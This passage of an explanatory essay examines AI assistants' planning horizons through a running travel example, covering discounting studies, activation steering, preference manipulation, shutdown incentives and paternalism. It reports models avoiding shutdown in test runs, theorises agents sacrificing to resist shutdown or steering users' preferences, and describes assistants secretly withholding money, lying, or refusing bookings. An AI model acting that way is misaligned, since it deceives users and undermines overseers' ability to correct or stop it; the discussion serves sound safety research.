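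These and related methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially the part of layer 24 that moves information between words. At the end of the user's message, the model's activity ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries but didn't yet separate the two choices. The choices had separated by the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model had turned a period of time into a preference for one option before it began its answer.

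The researchers then tried to change the preference by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity. At layer 22, this multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and the opposite pattern favoured short-term answers. When the model wrote freely, its text shifted between handling emergencies and planning strategy. Adding the pattern at greater strength made the writing worse. The best layers for changing the preference were 19 to 22, although the probes detected it most accurately at layer 26.

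The technique makes long-term answers more or less likely, but it can't set an assistant's horizon to a specific length, such as five years. The same layers carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning has been, so steering them could change more than the model's time horizon. The experiments used one small model and mainly one financial task, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence for steering suggestive. They hope developers will eventually monitor a model's internal horizon while it works and intervene if it drifts, though someone would still have to decide what the right horizon is.

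### Other measurements

Earlier research found the opposite of the questionnaire result. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used the same hyperbolic formula with delays from one month to 50 years, and every model it tested discounted more steeply than people. Newer models may be more patient, or the two sets of questions may produce different answers.

*EconEvals* (2025) offers some support for the first explanation. Its prompt is closer to an assistant's job because it asks the model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. With a one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its choices fitted an annual interest rate under 20%, far below the 58% implied by the Kirby score for Claude. But the range of offers affects how patient a model appears, and this test considers only rates from 0%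 to 20%, so it could not have produced 58%.

The shape of the discounting also matters. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 some months later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and it fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future. But an assistant that discounted hyperbolically might recommend the course in one year and advise against it in the next.

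Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, compared seven models with survey answers from 53 countries. They asked what sum X in one year, and what sum Y in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now, then calculated

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX)

The models' β and δ were higher than almost every country's, which means less present bias and more long-run patience. Erdem and Ashok also report a δ above 1 for four models, which would mean valuing later money more than earlier money. They take this as a failure of reasoning, but the problem may lie in the calculation, because the models' median answers in their own summary, $100 to $110 for one year and $150 to $310 for ten, give a δ of at most 0.97.

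In another test, reported in *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. Qwen3-8B needed a larger extra payment to accept a longer delay, as most people would, but the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, needed less, even though it reasoned before answering. A single k can't describe Qwen3-4B's choices, because in the formula, longer delays always reduce value.

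A user's nationality can also affect the price a model puts on her time. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models how much compensation a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment, changing only her country. Averaged across models, the amount was $12.20 for countries in Europe and $7.50 for those in Africa. National scores for patience explained less than 30% of the variation in any model's answers, while average income explained over 80% for two of them. A one-hour delay has more to do with the value of lost time than with a planning horizon. Still, an assistant that accepted delays on this basis would accept less compensation for a poorer user's time, and she would probably not find out.

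### From answers to plans

A questionnaire presents both options, with their amounts and dates, but an assistant planning a year of travel has to find out that the course exists before it can weigh the later income. A model could choose the larger, later payment in all 27 questions and still consider nothing after December when planning a trip. It could also consider outcomes decades away but prefer money now.

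The model may also recognise the test. The model that Mazyaki and colleagues quote identified the questions it was given as a classic experiment for measuring how people discount rewards. Its answers may have reflected knowledge of economics, with little connection to how it would spend someone's money.

A better test would give an assistant a long planning task with a later cost that it would find only by looking. Researchers could use the $800 fee for letting the traveller's professional licence lapse. They could move the fee back a year at a time, from next January to as far as ten years away, and record when it disappears from the assistant's plans. They could then tell the assistant about the fee and see whether it acts on it. The first result would show how far ahead the assistant searches, and the second would show how much weight it gives to what it knows.

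### Bias or correction

A patient default is a bias if the user's impatience reflects what she wants or needs. The traveller may prefer $50 now to $100 in 180 days because her rent is due on Friday. The default could correct her impatience if it is present bias that she would reject on reflection, but an assistant can't tell that it is just because most people are less patient than the assistant.

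The same default also affects different users in opposite ways. Someone who would wait a year for 5% interest is far more patient than a k of 0.0016 implies, so a model with that default would push her towards taking money early.

Neither description seems to fit the models researchers have tested. A correction would have to move people reliably towards something they endorse, but these models' patience can change with the order of the options, the range of offers or an instruction to reason first. A steadier default would be easier to examine and disclose, but it would still suit some users better than others.

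### Whether the assistant's horizon should count

The best reason to let an assistant's horizon influence a plan is that the assistant may foresee problems the user can't. It can check licensing rules, visa limits and cancellation fees for years she hasn't thought about. It also can't take the beach holiday that tempts her to reverse a plan, so that temptation needn't affect its advice. Anderson and colleagues point out that people trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things for someone's long-term good.

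This is a better reason for the assistant to look far ahead for consequences than for it to weigh them by its own standards. An assistant that knows about the $800 fee has good reason to tell the traveller, but knowing about the fee doesn't establish how much $800 in January should matter compared with another week in Lisbon now.

The main argument against giving the assistant's weights any authority is that it doesn't live through the years it helps the user plan. It loses nothing by waiting 180 days. It won't miss the trip, pay the rent or grow too old to travel, so its willingness to wait is no evidence that waiting is worthwhile for the user. A friend who advised patience would at least know from experience what waiting is like, while the assistant has only descriptions of it and a training process that rewarded its answers for other reasons.

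This objection is stronger when an assistant has many users. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, and it conceded that one default could not suit them all. An assistant that favors the short term could move millions of decisions in the same direction, far more than an impatient friend could.

An assistant still needs to put some weight on the future when the user hasn't specified any and the decision is too small to justify a question. For money, it could use the interest rate at which she can save or borrow, a fact about her circumstances that she can check. At 5% a year, the income from the course is worth about $5,195 today, so the assistant would have good reason to mention it. If she could borrow only at 40%, the income would be worth about $2,442, and the $3,000 course would look much less attractive. The assistant can't use an interest rate to compare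 visiting her grandmother this year with visiting next year, so it has to ask her about that.

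## What a longer horizon does to an assistant's plans

A longer horizon changes both how much later years count and how an assistant plans. The assistant has to rely on forecasts that are more likely to be wrong. It also has more time to change what its user wants, and more reason to hold back money and stay in service.

### When forecasts are wrong

The example so far assumes that the course is certain to pay $1,200 a year. If it had an even chance of paying nothing, its expected return over five years would fall from $6,000 to $3,000, which is exactly its price. An assistant that knew those odds could count all five years and still get the answer right. But it might have data on only four graduates, all of whom got the extra income. That would happen one time in sixteen even if half of all graduates got nothing. The assistant would then report a $3,000 gain that doesn't exist, while one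 that counted only this year would never have used the forecast.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why a planner with an imperfect model of the world can do better by looking less far ahead. They separate the horizon over which someone judges the results from the horizon the planner uses, and give each its own discount factor, γₑ for judging and γ for planning. The planner estimates from limited data what each action leads to, treats the estimates as true, and picks the policy that looks best. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.) Its loss is the shortfall from the best possible policy, with both judged in the real world using γₑ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

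Loss ≤ R(γₑ−γ) / ((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

R is the largest reward in any period, S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each situation. Π is the number of policies that could be best at the chosen γ, depending on how the world works.

The first term, the loss from ignoring later rewards, equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 when the results are judged at 0.99 therefore gives 100 − 10, or 90 periods' worth of the largest reward. The second term, the loss from trusting the estimates, grows with the square of the planner's effective horizon and shrinks as the data accumulate. If we write ε for the square root and hold Π fixed, the sum is smallest at an effective horizon of 1/(4ε). Four times as much data halves ε,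 which doubles the best horizon.

A longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, and so more chances to pick one that only looks good. When the discount factor γ is 0, only one policy can be best, assuming no ties: taking the largest immediate reward every time. With ten situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best once γ is close enough to 1. An assistant that compares many courses runs the same risk. If 20 courses would each really return $3,000 and the assistant's forecasts had a typical error of $1,000, the best-looking course would seem to return about $4,870.

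Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of past behaviour and judged the results with a discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of a hundred steps. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of fewer than three steps. The bound is too loose to set a horizon. For a problem this small, it would give an effective horizon of ten steps only after about 11,000 observations of every action in every situation.

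The random problems also suit short horizons, because the effects of an early choice fade quickly. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a lower discount factor does harm in some settings, and that whether it helps depends partly on how quickly these effects fade. Short-range planning suits the course less well, since a decision this January affects the next five years.

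That paper calls the technique *discount regularisation*. Regularisation means deliberately simplifying what a program learns so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in its data. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that lowering the discount factor from γ to γₚ leads to the same policy as keeping γ and blending every forecast with one common forecast, weighted at (γ − γₚ)/γ. A planner that uses 0.76 in place of 0.95 gives the common forecast a weight of 20%. In effect, it plans as if different actions led to more similar futures than its data suggest.

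A weight of 20% on the common forecast is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation for every four real ones. An action with 100 real observations therefore gets 25 imaginary ones, while an action with four gets only one. A sensible planner would make the largest corrections where it has the least data. In the example of the traveller's licence, her assistant can look up the $800 reinstatement fee, but its forecast of the extra income is based on only a few graduates. If the two are equally delayed, a shorter horizon reduces the weight of both by the same proportion.

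Other researchers therefore let the horizon vary. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets it for each situation based on how much error the model would accumulate from there, and reports more efficient learning. *AdaGamma* (2026) varies the discount factor by situation. *POMRL* (2022) lengthens the horizon as the model improves. An assistant could similarly take account of fees and contracts decades ahead but give little weight to income forecasts beyond a few years.

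Shortening the horizon everywhere can also prevent a planner from ever finishing a task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that a plan that minimises discounted costs may never reach its goal, even when it could. Suppose the traveller can pay $300 a year to store her furniture, or $2,000 once to ship it home. At γ = 0.8, the discounted cost of storing it forever is 300/(1 − 0.8), or $1,500, so the assistant keeps paying for storage. By the seventh year she has spent more than shipping would have cost, but the assistant makes the same comparison every year and never ships the furniture. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost of storage is $3,000, so the assistant ships the furniture at once.

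An assistant should judge a plan's results over the user's stated or reflective horizon, even when it plans over a shorter one. Where its forecasts are poor, it might serve a user with a thirty-year reflective horizon best by planning only five years ahead. It should then tell her that it ignored the later years because it can't predict them, since she may otherwise assume that they don't matter.

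### Changing what the user wants

An assistant can also succeed by changing the standard its user judges it by. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

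Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function, the rule that scores each action, so it can't represent a user whose preferences change. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the user's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The reward functions for two values of θ may score the same action differently, and there may be no plan that is best under both.

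In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state he scores this at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the assistant adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, one exposure totals −100, two total zero and three total +100. An assistant that optimises over more than two steps will therefore convert him.

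The same thing could happen more slowly to the traveller. Say her assistant's training rewards it for her satisfaction each month. Arranging the elaborate trips she likes scores 5 a month. Steering her towards package holidays scores only 2 a month for the first two months, while she resists. After that it scores 7 a month, because package holidays are easy to arrange well. Over four months, the elaborate trips score more, 20 to 18. Steering her scores more over six months, 32 to 30, and over a year, 74 to 60.

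Carroll and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that there are two possible reward functions, that the change between them is one-way, and that events unfold without chance. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal plan over a long enough horizon includes making the change. Any initial loss from the change affects only how long the horizon must be. The theorem applies to assistants scored by whatever the user wants at each moment, and many recommendation systems treat clicks in roughly this way.

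A short horizon isn't safe either, because some influence works immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead will always choose it, while one that looks further can take that lost trust into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow influence time to work, but it also reveals delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence the user.

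They then compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement an assistant should maximise.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the user's at each moment | it can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | the user's at the end | it can pay to do anything that wins her over by then |
| Initial reward | the user's at the start | she can't change her mind, and may be miserable later |
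| Natural shifts | the user's as she would have become without the assistant | it gives up on helping her improve on that path, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | the user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | often the assistant can do nothing |
| Myopic reward | the user's at the next step only | clickbait still pays, and the assistant is less capable |
| Privileged reward | one version of the user that someone has chosen as correct | someone has to choose, and influence can still pay |
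| ParetoUD | every version of the user she could become | often the assistant can do nothing |

The third row is the most surprising, because an assistant that serves only the user's original wishes seems to have no reason to change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate being one. An assistant that maximised his original wishes would push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he became.

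ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious. It allows a plan only if every version of the user rates it at least as highly as having no help from the assistant. Among those plans, it rules out any that another plan improves on for one version of the user without being worse for the others. Finding the traveller the same seat for $80 less would pass. Booking the course might not, because the version of her who has travelled for a year may think the money was wasted. The rule therefore permits useful errands but would block most advice about how to live.

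The model also leaves out some of what an assistant needs to know. It includes only the versions of the user that she could actually become, so it may exclude the person she would be after ideal reflection. Her reward functions can't directly express that she minds being influenced. The model also uses inaction as its baseline, which is hard to define for an assistant that people consult every day. If the traveller's assistant never mentions the course, that silence also affects what she comes to want.

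*Constructive Alignment* proposes governing how the user's preferences change instead of choosing one version of her as the judge. It treats alignment as a control problem in which the assistant's actions affect both the world and the user's preferences, and the designer tries to keep the changes in her preferences within acceptable limits. Over time, her values should stay coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and she should endorse them on reflection and remain able to act when the future is uncertain.

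The proposal separates four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. If the traveller moves from elaborate trips to package holidays, only a practical goal may have changed. If she stops thinking of herself as someone who travels, the change is deeper, and the assistant has more reason to check how it came about. In the psychological research that *Constructive Alignment* reviews, making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with, which suggests that an assistant should be most careful with preferences of this kind. That applies to time horizons, since few people have firm views about how to weigh this year against the next five.

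Any limit on how much an assistant may change a user's preferences must also specify the period over which change is measured. A designer who reviewed preferences weekly would miss a shift that looks negligible each week but can replace someone's goals within two years. One who compared the user only with herself ten years ago would count ordinary growing up as a warning sign. The designer would also have to decide which causes of change are legitimate, because the size of the change alone doesn't distinguish a user who comes to love her work after taking a course from one whose assistant wore her down.

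### When a reserve is worth holding

A reserve is money, time, access or options that a planner sets aside for possible later use. The planner gives something up immediately and usually benefits only later, so the reserve's value depends heavily on the planning horizon.

Suppose the traveller could keep back $1,000. Each later year brings a 20% chance of an emergency, in which having the cash would be worth $2,500 to her because she would otherwise have to borrow on bad terms. The emergency uses up the reserve. If the assistant counts one later year, the reserve is worth 0.2 × $2,500, or $500. A second year adds another $400, since there is an 80% chance that she still has the money, and a third adds $320. The total reaches $1,220 only with the third year, so an assistant that counted fewer would spend the $1,000 on travel. (This gives no value to money left over at the end. If she could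 then spend it, even one later year would be enough.)

A very patient assistant can make the opposite mistake and wait too long. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a rule that a planner should hold a reward while it grows faster than the planner discounts it, and collect it when the two rates become equal. If savings earn 5% a year and the assistant discounts at 3%, the rates never become equal, so the assistant never spends the reserve. If the traveller also had a 3% chance each year of becoming too ill to travel, the total discount rate would be about 6%, which exceeds the 5% growth, and the assistant would release the money for travel at once.

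Such extreme results depend on every dollar being equally useful. Tannira and Bettencourt show that when each extra dollar brings less benefit than the last, the best plan spreads spending over time. The traveller's second week in Lisbon is probably worth more to her than her tenth, so a sensible assistant would spend part of the money each year. But it would still spend more slowly the less it discounted the future, and a user who never asked for a reserve might notice only that her holidays had become cheaper.

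### Patience and the off switch

An assistant that plans to use a reserve in ten years may also plan to still be running then. Its plan may fail if the user switches it off or moves to a competitor. The longer its horizon, the more it stands to lose by its own measure if that happens, and the more it may give up to prevent it.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) formalizes this using an artificial agent with a shutdown button. He assumes that a number can represent how fully the agent achieves its goals in each period. A future is then a list of these numbers, ending in "shutdown" if someone presses the button. Statements about what the agent prefers need only describe how it chooses.

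An agent is patient about a particular trade if it would give up an amount e in one period to gain some multiple of e later, and would refuse an extra e in that period if it led to a large enough loss later. Thornley's theorem applies to any agent that meets four conditions. Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Given any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. And it cares only about how much it achieves in each period and when someone presses the button. For every trade about which it is patient, such an agent is willing to sacrifice e earlier either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. The more patient it is, the larger that sacrifice can be.

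The proof compares an ordinary future with one that is the same until the agent shuts down. If the agent ranks the ordinary future at least as high, then a future in which it sacrifices e and gains more later ranks higher still, so it would make that sacrifice to avoid being shut down. If it ranks shutdown higher, then by the reverse reasoning it would give up e to be shut down.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. Suppose it can either discover 50 facts today and be shut down tomorrow, or spend today preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts tomorrow. It will prevent the shutdown if, other things equal, it is indifferent between being shut down tomorrow and running for one more day without discovering anything.

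Under exponential discounting, the amount an agent would give up to avoid shutdown can rise quickly as its horizon lengthens. An agent with discount factor γ that gains one unit in every period while it runs, and nothing afterwards, would give up as much as γ/(1 − γ) units now to avoid shutting down next period. That is 1 unit at γ = 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach. But an agent with no patience would be useless, and more patience makes an agent both more useful and more willing to make sacrifices to interfere with the shutdown button. The developer would have to ensure that interfering always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept. That may be possible for an assistant that can only use booking websites. It is harder for one that manages a user's savings and correspondence, because one misleading email might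 persuade her to keep it.

Developers could also train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that they could tell whether it had learned a general aversion or only avoided the methods that came up in training. For example, an assistant might never block a cancellation but still exaggerate what the user would lose by cancelling. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain from interfering.

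Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried. He argues that existing theorems and experiments need further assumptions and evidence to show that people couldn't shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these can outweigh its interest in staying on. He also distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences. His dog, for example, prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An assistant might similarly prefer to finish a thirty-year savings plan unless its user asks it to stop.

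The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting a particular problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

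In one test, AI models avoided shutdown when they were only trying to finish a short list of problems, so a long horizon isn't necessary for this behavior. But the test didn't vary how far ahead the models planned or what they would have to give up to avoid shutdown, so it gives little evidence about whether assistants that plan further ahead would give up more. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant a plan that produces its benefits after one, five or twenty simulated years, telling it that its user intends to replace it, and recording how much of her money it spends to discourage her from doing so.

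### Flexible resources under the user's control

An assistant may be able to prepare for a distant future without deciding what that future should contain. Christiano, who proposed judging each step by what the user would think after long reflection, argues that many long-term goals require much the same things, such as money, knowledge and security. An assistant could gather these for its user and let her decide later how to use them. It would then be serving her present wish for flexible resources that she controls, and would not need to know her goals for the next thirty years.

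This matters to Christiano partly because some AI systems might pursue long-term goals of their own. Those systems would accumulate resources, and people whose assistants planned only for the next task would fall behind. He thinks people could keep up if their assistants were equally good at recognising useful resources and the people kept control of what the assistants gathered.

For the traveller, $3,000 in savings is more flexible than the course. She could spend it on the course next year, on rent, or on a flight to see her grandmother. If the assistant's forecast of the extra income turned out to be wrong, she would still have the money. But if the course does bring in $1,200 a year, taking it a year later delays all of that income by a year. The assistant still needs a horizon to decide how much to save, because the case for saving another $1,000 depends on how many later years count.

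The argument depends heavily on what "control" means. If the money is in the traveller's name but only the assistant can log in, she owns it without controlling it. The same is true if she can log in but would have to wait 90 days and pay a $900 penalty to get the money, at least when her rent is due on Friday. So control depends on what she could do without the assistant's cooperation, and on the delay and expense of doing it.

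The traveller doesn't have to understand an investment strategy to control the money in it. Most people couldn't explain how their pension fund chooses its shares, but they can look up their balance and move it elsewhere. She could test her control by withdrawing $100 without the assistant's help and checking that the right amount arrives. A balance on a screen would be weaker evidence, since the assistant may have produced it.

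This test fails when resources are useful only as parts of a plan. Suppose the assistant has built up part-paid bookings, loyalty points and options on two flats, together worth $3,000 if used in the right order. The traveller could cancel any of them, but she might recover only $600 if she dismissed the assistant. She has hardly any of the choices that these resources give the assistant. If she can't follow the plan, the assistant should prefer resources that would keep their value if she dismissed it, even if they earn somewhat less.

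Christiano's standard is what the user would conclude on reflection, which rules out an assistant that merely makes her feel in control. But if the assistant also predicts what she would conclude, it is judging its own conduct, and a wrong prediction could hide a mistake about how much control she has. A second assistant from another developer could audit the accounts and tell her what she would have left if she dismissed the first. That would help her evaluate a plan she can't understand on her own, although two assistants with similar training might miss the same problems.

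She could also have full control of the money while the assistant influences what she wants to spend it on. If she can withdraw $3,000 at any time, but the assistant has spent two years persuading her that she never liked travelling, she has kept her money but lost some of her independence. An adequate test of control would therefore have to cover the assistant's influence on what she wants as well as her access to the money.

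### Counting the user's options

Some researchers have tried to make the user's freedom of choice the objective, which they call *empowerment*. In its usual form, empowerment measures how much a person's actions over the next n steps could determine the situation she ends up in. If her actions have predictable results, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she could reach in n steps, so it is 0 if she can reach only one and 3 if she can reach eight. When chance plays a part, situations she can't reliably bring about count for less.

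An assistant that maximised its user's empowerment would still need a time horizon, n, even if it seemed not to need a theory of what is good for her. Suppose that the traveller could be in any of eight cities next month if she kept her $3,000, but only two if she enrolled in the course. Suppose also that in five years she could choose from 32 combinations of job and place if she had taken the course, but only 16 if she had not. The assistant would favour keeping the money if it planned one month ahead, and enrolling if it planned five years ahead.

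| Period over which options count | Empowerment without the course | Empowerment with the course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 1 |
| 5 years | 4 | 5 |

The assistant would advise against the course if it planned over one month and in favour of it if it planned over five years, without considering her preferences in either case. Other versions of the objective have the same gap. One averages how well she could achieve many possible goals and uses a discount factor to weight later periods. Another counts only the choices open to her at the next step, which makes the horizon as short as possible.

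Someone also has to decide which situations count as different. Travel offers thousands of options if every hotel in Lisbon is a separate situation, but almost none if only a change of career counts. A developer could reverse the assistant's advice by changing which situations count as different.

Preserving options can also prevent a user from ever using them. Engineers have added empowerment to systems that share control of an aircraft with a human pilot. When the system gave too much weight to empowerment, it kept the aircraft hovering, because a hovering aircraft can still go in any direction, and counteracted the pilot's attempts to land. Enrolling in a course, buying a house or marrying someone also closes off alternatives, and an assistant that only counted options would discourage all three. Combining empowerment with an estimate of what the user wants would help, but the designer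 would then have to decide how to weight the two.

Options also depend on what the user believes. If the assistant measured empowerment by the futures she thinks she can reach, it could raise her score by telling her that she could work anywhere after the course. Measuring it by the futures she can really reach avoids the incentive to exaggerate, but requires the assistant to forecast them. It could do this fairly well over one month, but a five-year forecast would depend on the same few graduates as its forecast of her income.

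## Preparing further ahead than the user wants

An assistant that plans further ahead than its user will find more reasons to act for her later self. It might tell her about a course that would help her in future years, set aside money for it, or decline to book an expensive flight. Looking further ahead doesn't itself limit her choices, but setting aside her money or declining the booking does. Philosophers discuss such acts as *paternalism*, which means interfering with a person's choices without their consent and for their own good.

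### Three conditions for paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X does not have Y's consent, and
3. X's only reason is a belief that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

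The first condition is the hardest to define. Threatening force, lying, imposing requirements and withholding information someone has a right to know all clearly meet it. But suppose a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves her share to her brother and tells him to use it for her benefit. She had no legal claim to the money, so it's hard to say what freedom she has lost. The traveller's case is easier because the $12,000 already belongs to her.

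The second condition covers acting without the user's knowledge as well as against her wishes. If she never finds out what her assistant did, her failure to object doesn't count as consent.

The third condition separates paternalism from other wrongs. If an assistant steers the traveller towards the course because its developer earns a commission, it is exploiting her, not acting for her welfare. People often have mixed motives, and Dworkin wonders whether requiring a single reason is too strict. A developer can at least test an assistant's reason by changing the facts. If the assistant still holds back $3,000 when the course wouldn't raise her income, then raising her income wasn't its reason.

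### Six acts in the travel example

The table applies these conditions to six things the assistant might do after finding the course. In each case the user has asked only for a year of travel, and the assistant acts for the sake of her later income.

| What the assistant does | Whether it interferes | What consent or disclosure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what the course would bring in over five years | No, because her money and options stay the same | Very little |
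| Mentions the course | No, unless it keeps pressing after she declines | She can tell it to drop the subject |
| Drafts an application at no cost and leaves it unsent | Hardly, though sending it would | With her permission, it could also send the application |
| Quietly holds back $3,000 | Yes | If it asks first, this is only a proposal |
| Words the options to steer her | Sometimes | If she sees both wordings, she can allow for the effect |
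| Refuses to book the trip | Depends on how easily she can book elsewhere | If it refuses openly and early, she has time to do so |

Mentioning the course gives the traveller an option she didn't know about, and she can ignore it. Withholding information is sometimes more paternalistic than offering it. Suppose the assistant finds a cheaper ticket that would let her afford fourteen months abroad, but doesn't mention it because a longer absence might hurt her career. She asked for help planning her travel, so she could reasonably expect to hear about the ticket.

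A draft application commits her to nothing as long as it stays on her own device. Once the assistant sends it, a college has her work history and may be holding a place for her, and she has to withdraw if she doesn't want it. Even an unsent draft influences her choice somewhat, because enrolling now takes one click while extending the trip would take an evening's work. Preparing the draft could also break OpenAI's ban on pursuing unstated goals, even if doing so isn't paternalistic.

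Interference clearly begins when the assistant holds back the $3,000. If it plans a $9,000 trip and tells the traveller this is the best it could find, it has lied to her and limited what she can do with her own money, without her consent and for her own good. Dworkin points out that many lies make an option harder to take without making it more expensive, and that the person can't see the difficulty. The traveller could still tell the assistant to spend the rest, but she believes no better trip exists.

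The assistant can avoid this problem by saying before booking, "This trip costs $9,000. You could keep the rest for a course, or I can spend it on a longer stay." Telling her afterwards is better than never telling her, but if fares have risen by $400 in the meantime, she pays for a decision she didn't make. Keeping $500 for missed connections is different because it serves the trip she asked for. Most travellers would probably welcome that, though the assistant should still mention it.

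Framing is harder to judge. The assistant can truthfully say that the course returns twice its price, or that it uses up a quarter of her travel money. Wording like this affects decisions. For example, people are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Dworkin considers a test on which an influence limits someone's autonomy if, once she noticed it, she would reject it and it would stop working. On this test, the first wording limits the traveller's autonomy only if learning why the assistant chose it would change her mind. The assistant can mostly avoid the problem by giving her both descriptions.

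When an assistant refuses to book a user's flights, she can at least see that it has refused. If she has other ways to book, she can buy the flights herself in ten minutes and loses very little. If the assistant holds her passwords and payment details, or the fare expires tonight, refusing may prevent the trip altogether. It also matters why the assistant refuses, since it is paternalistic to decline because she would have less money in five years, but not to decline because her account is empty.

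### Protecting a choice or overriding it

Interference may still be justified. *Soft paternalism* allows it only to protect people from choices that aren't informed or voluntary. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) similarly limits it to actions that the person did not choose "in a substantially voluntary way". *Hard paternalism* holds that interference is sometimes right even when people's choices are informed and voluntary.

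The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and a bystander can't warn him because they have no common language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does, the soft paternalist would let him go, while a hard paternalist might keep holding him.

An assistant can usually talk to its user, so soft paternalism rarely justifies more than a short pause. Suppose the traveller orders a non-refundable 120-day stay in a country where her visa allows 90 days. The assistant can hold the booking for the minute it takes to tell her. If she says she has already applied for an extension, it should book the stay. A longer delay makes sense only when she can't answer. For example, if she is on a plane when her scheduled deposit is due to go to a landlord whose account is on a list of known frauds,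 the assistant could reasonably delay the payment until she lands.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes with ends that seem mistaken. For example, a weak paternalist can make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if she prefers safety to convenience, but only a strong paternalist can if she cares more about the wind in her hair.

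If the traveller wrongly thinks that a year abroad will impress employers in her field, she is mistaken about means, and the assistant should tell her. But if they disagree about how much her income in year four should count against a month in Lisbon, they disagree about ends. Overriding her horizon therefore usually requires strong paternalism. The assistant could call her impatience a mistake to avoid this conclusion, but that assumes one of the disputed standards of welfare.

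Another defence of interference is that restricting people now can protect their freedom later, as in Mill's argument against letting anyone sell themselves into slavery. An assistant with a long horizon could defend nearly any cash reserve this way, since having more money always gives the user more options later. But a traveller who spends $12,000 on travel can still do what she likes with her life, though with less money, while the slave in Mill's example gives up almost all freedom for good.

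### How people decide that others should wait

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied why people restrict each other's choices about when to receive money. At a laboratory in Cologne, they asked 303 participants, called choice architects, to decide which of three payment plans to make available to a later participant. One menu contained €15 in six months, €3 on the day plus €10 in six months, and €5 on the day plus €1 in six months. Taking €3 on the day therefore reduced the total from €15 to €13, and taking €5 reduced it to €6.

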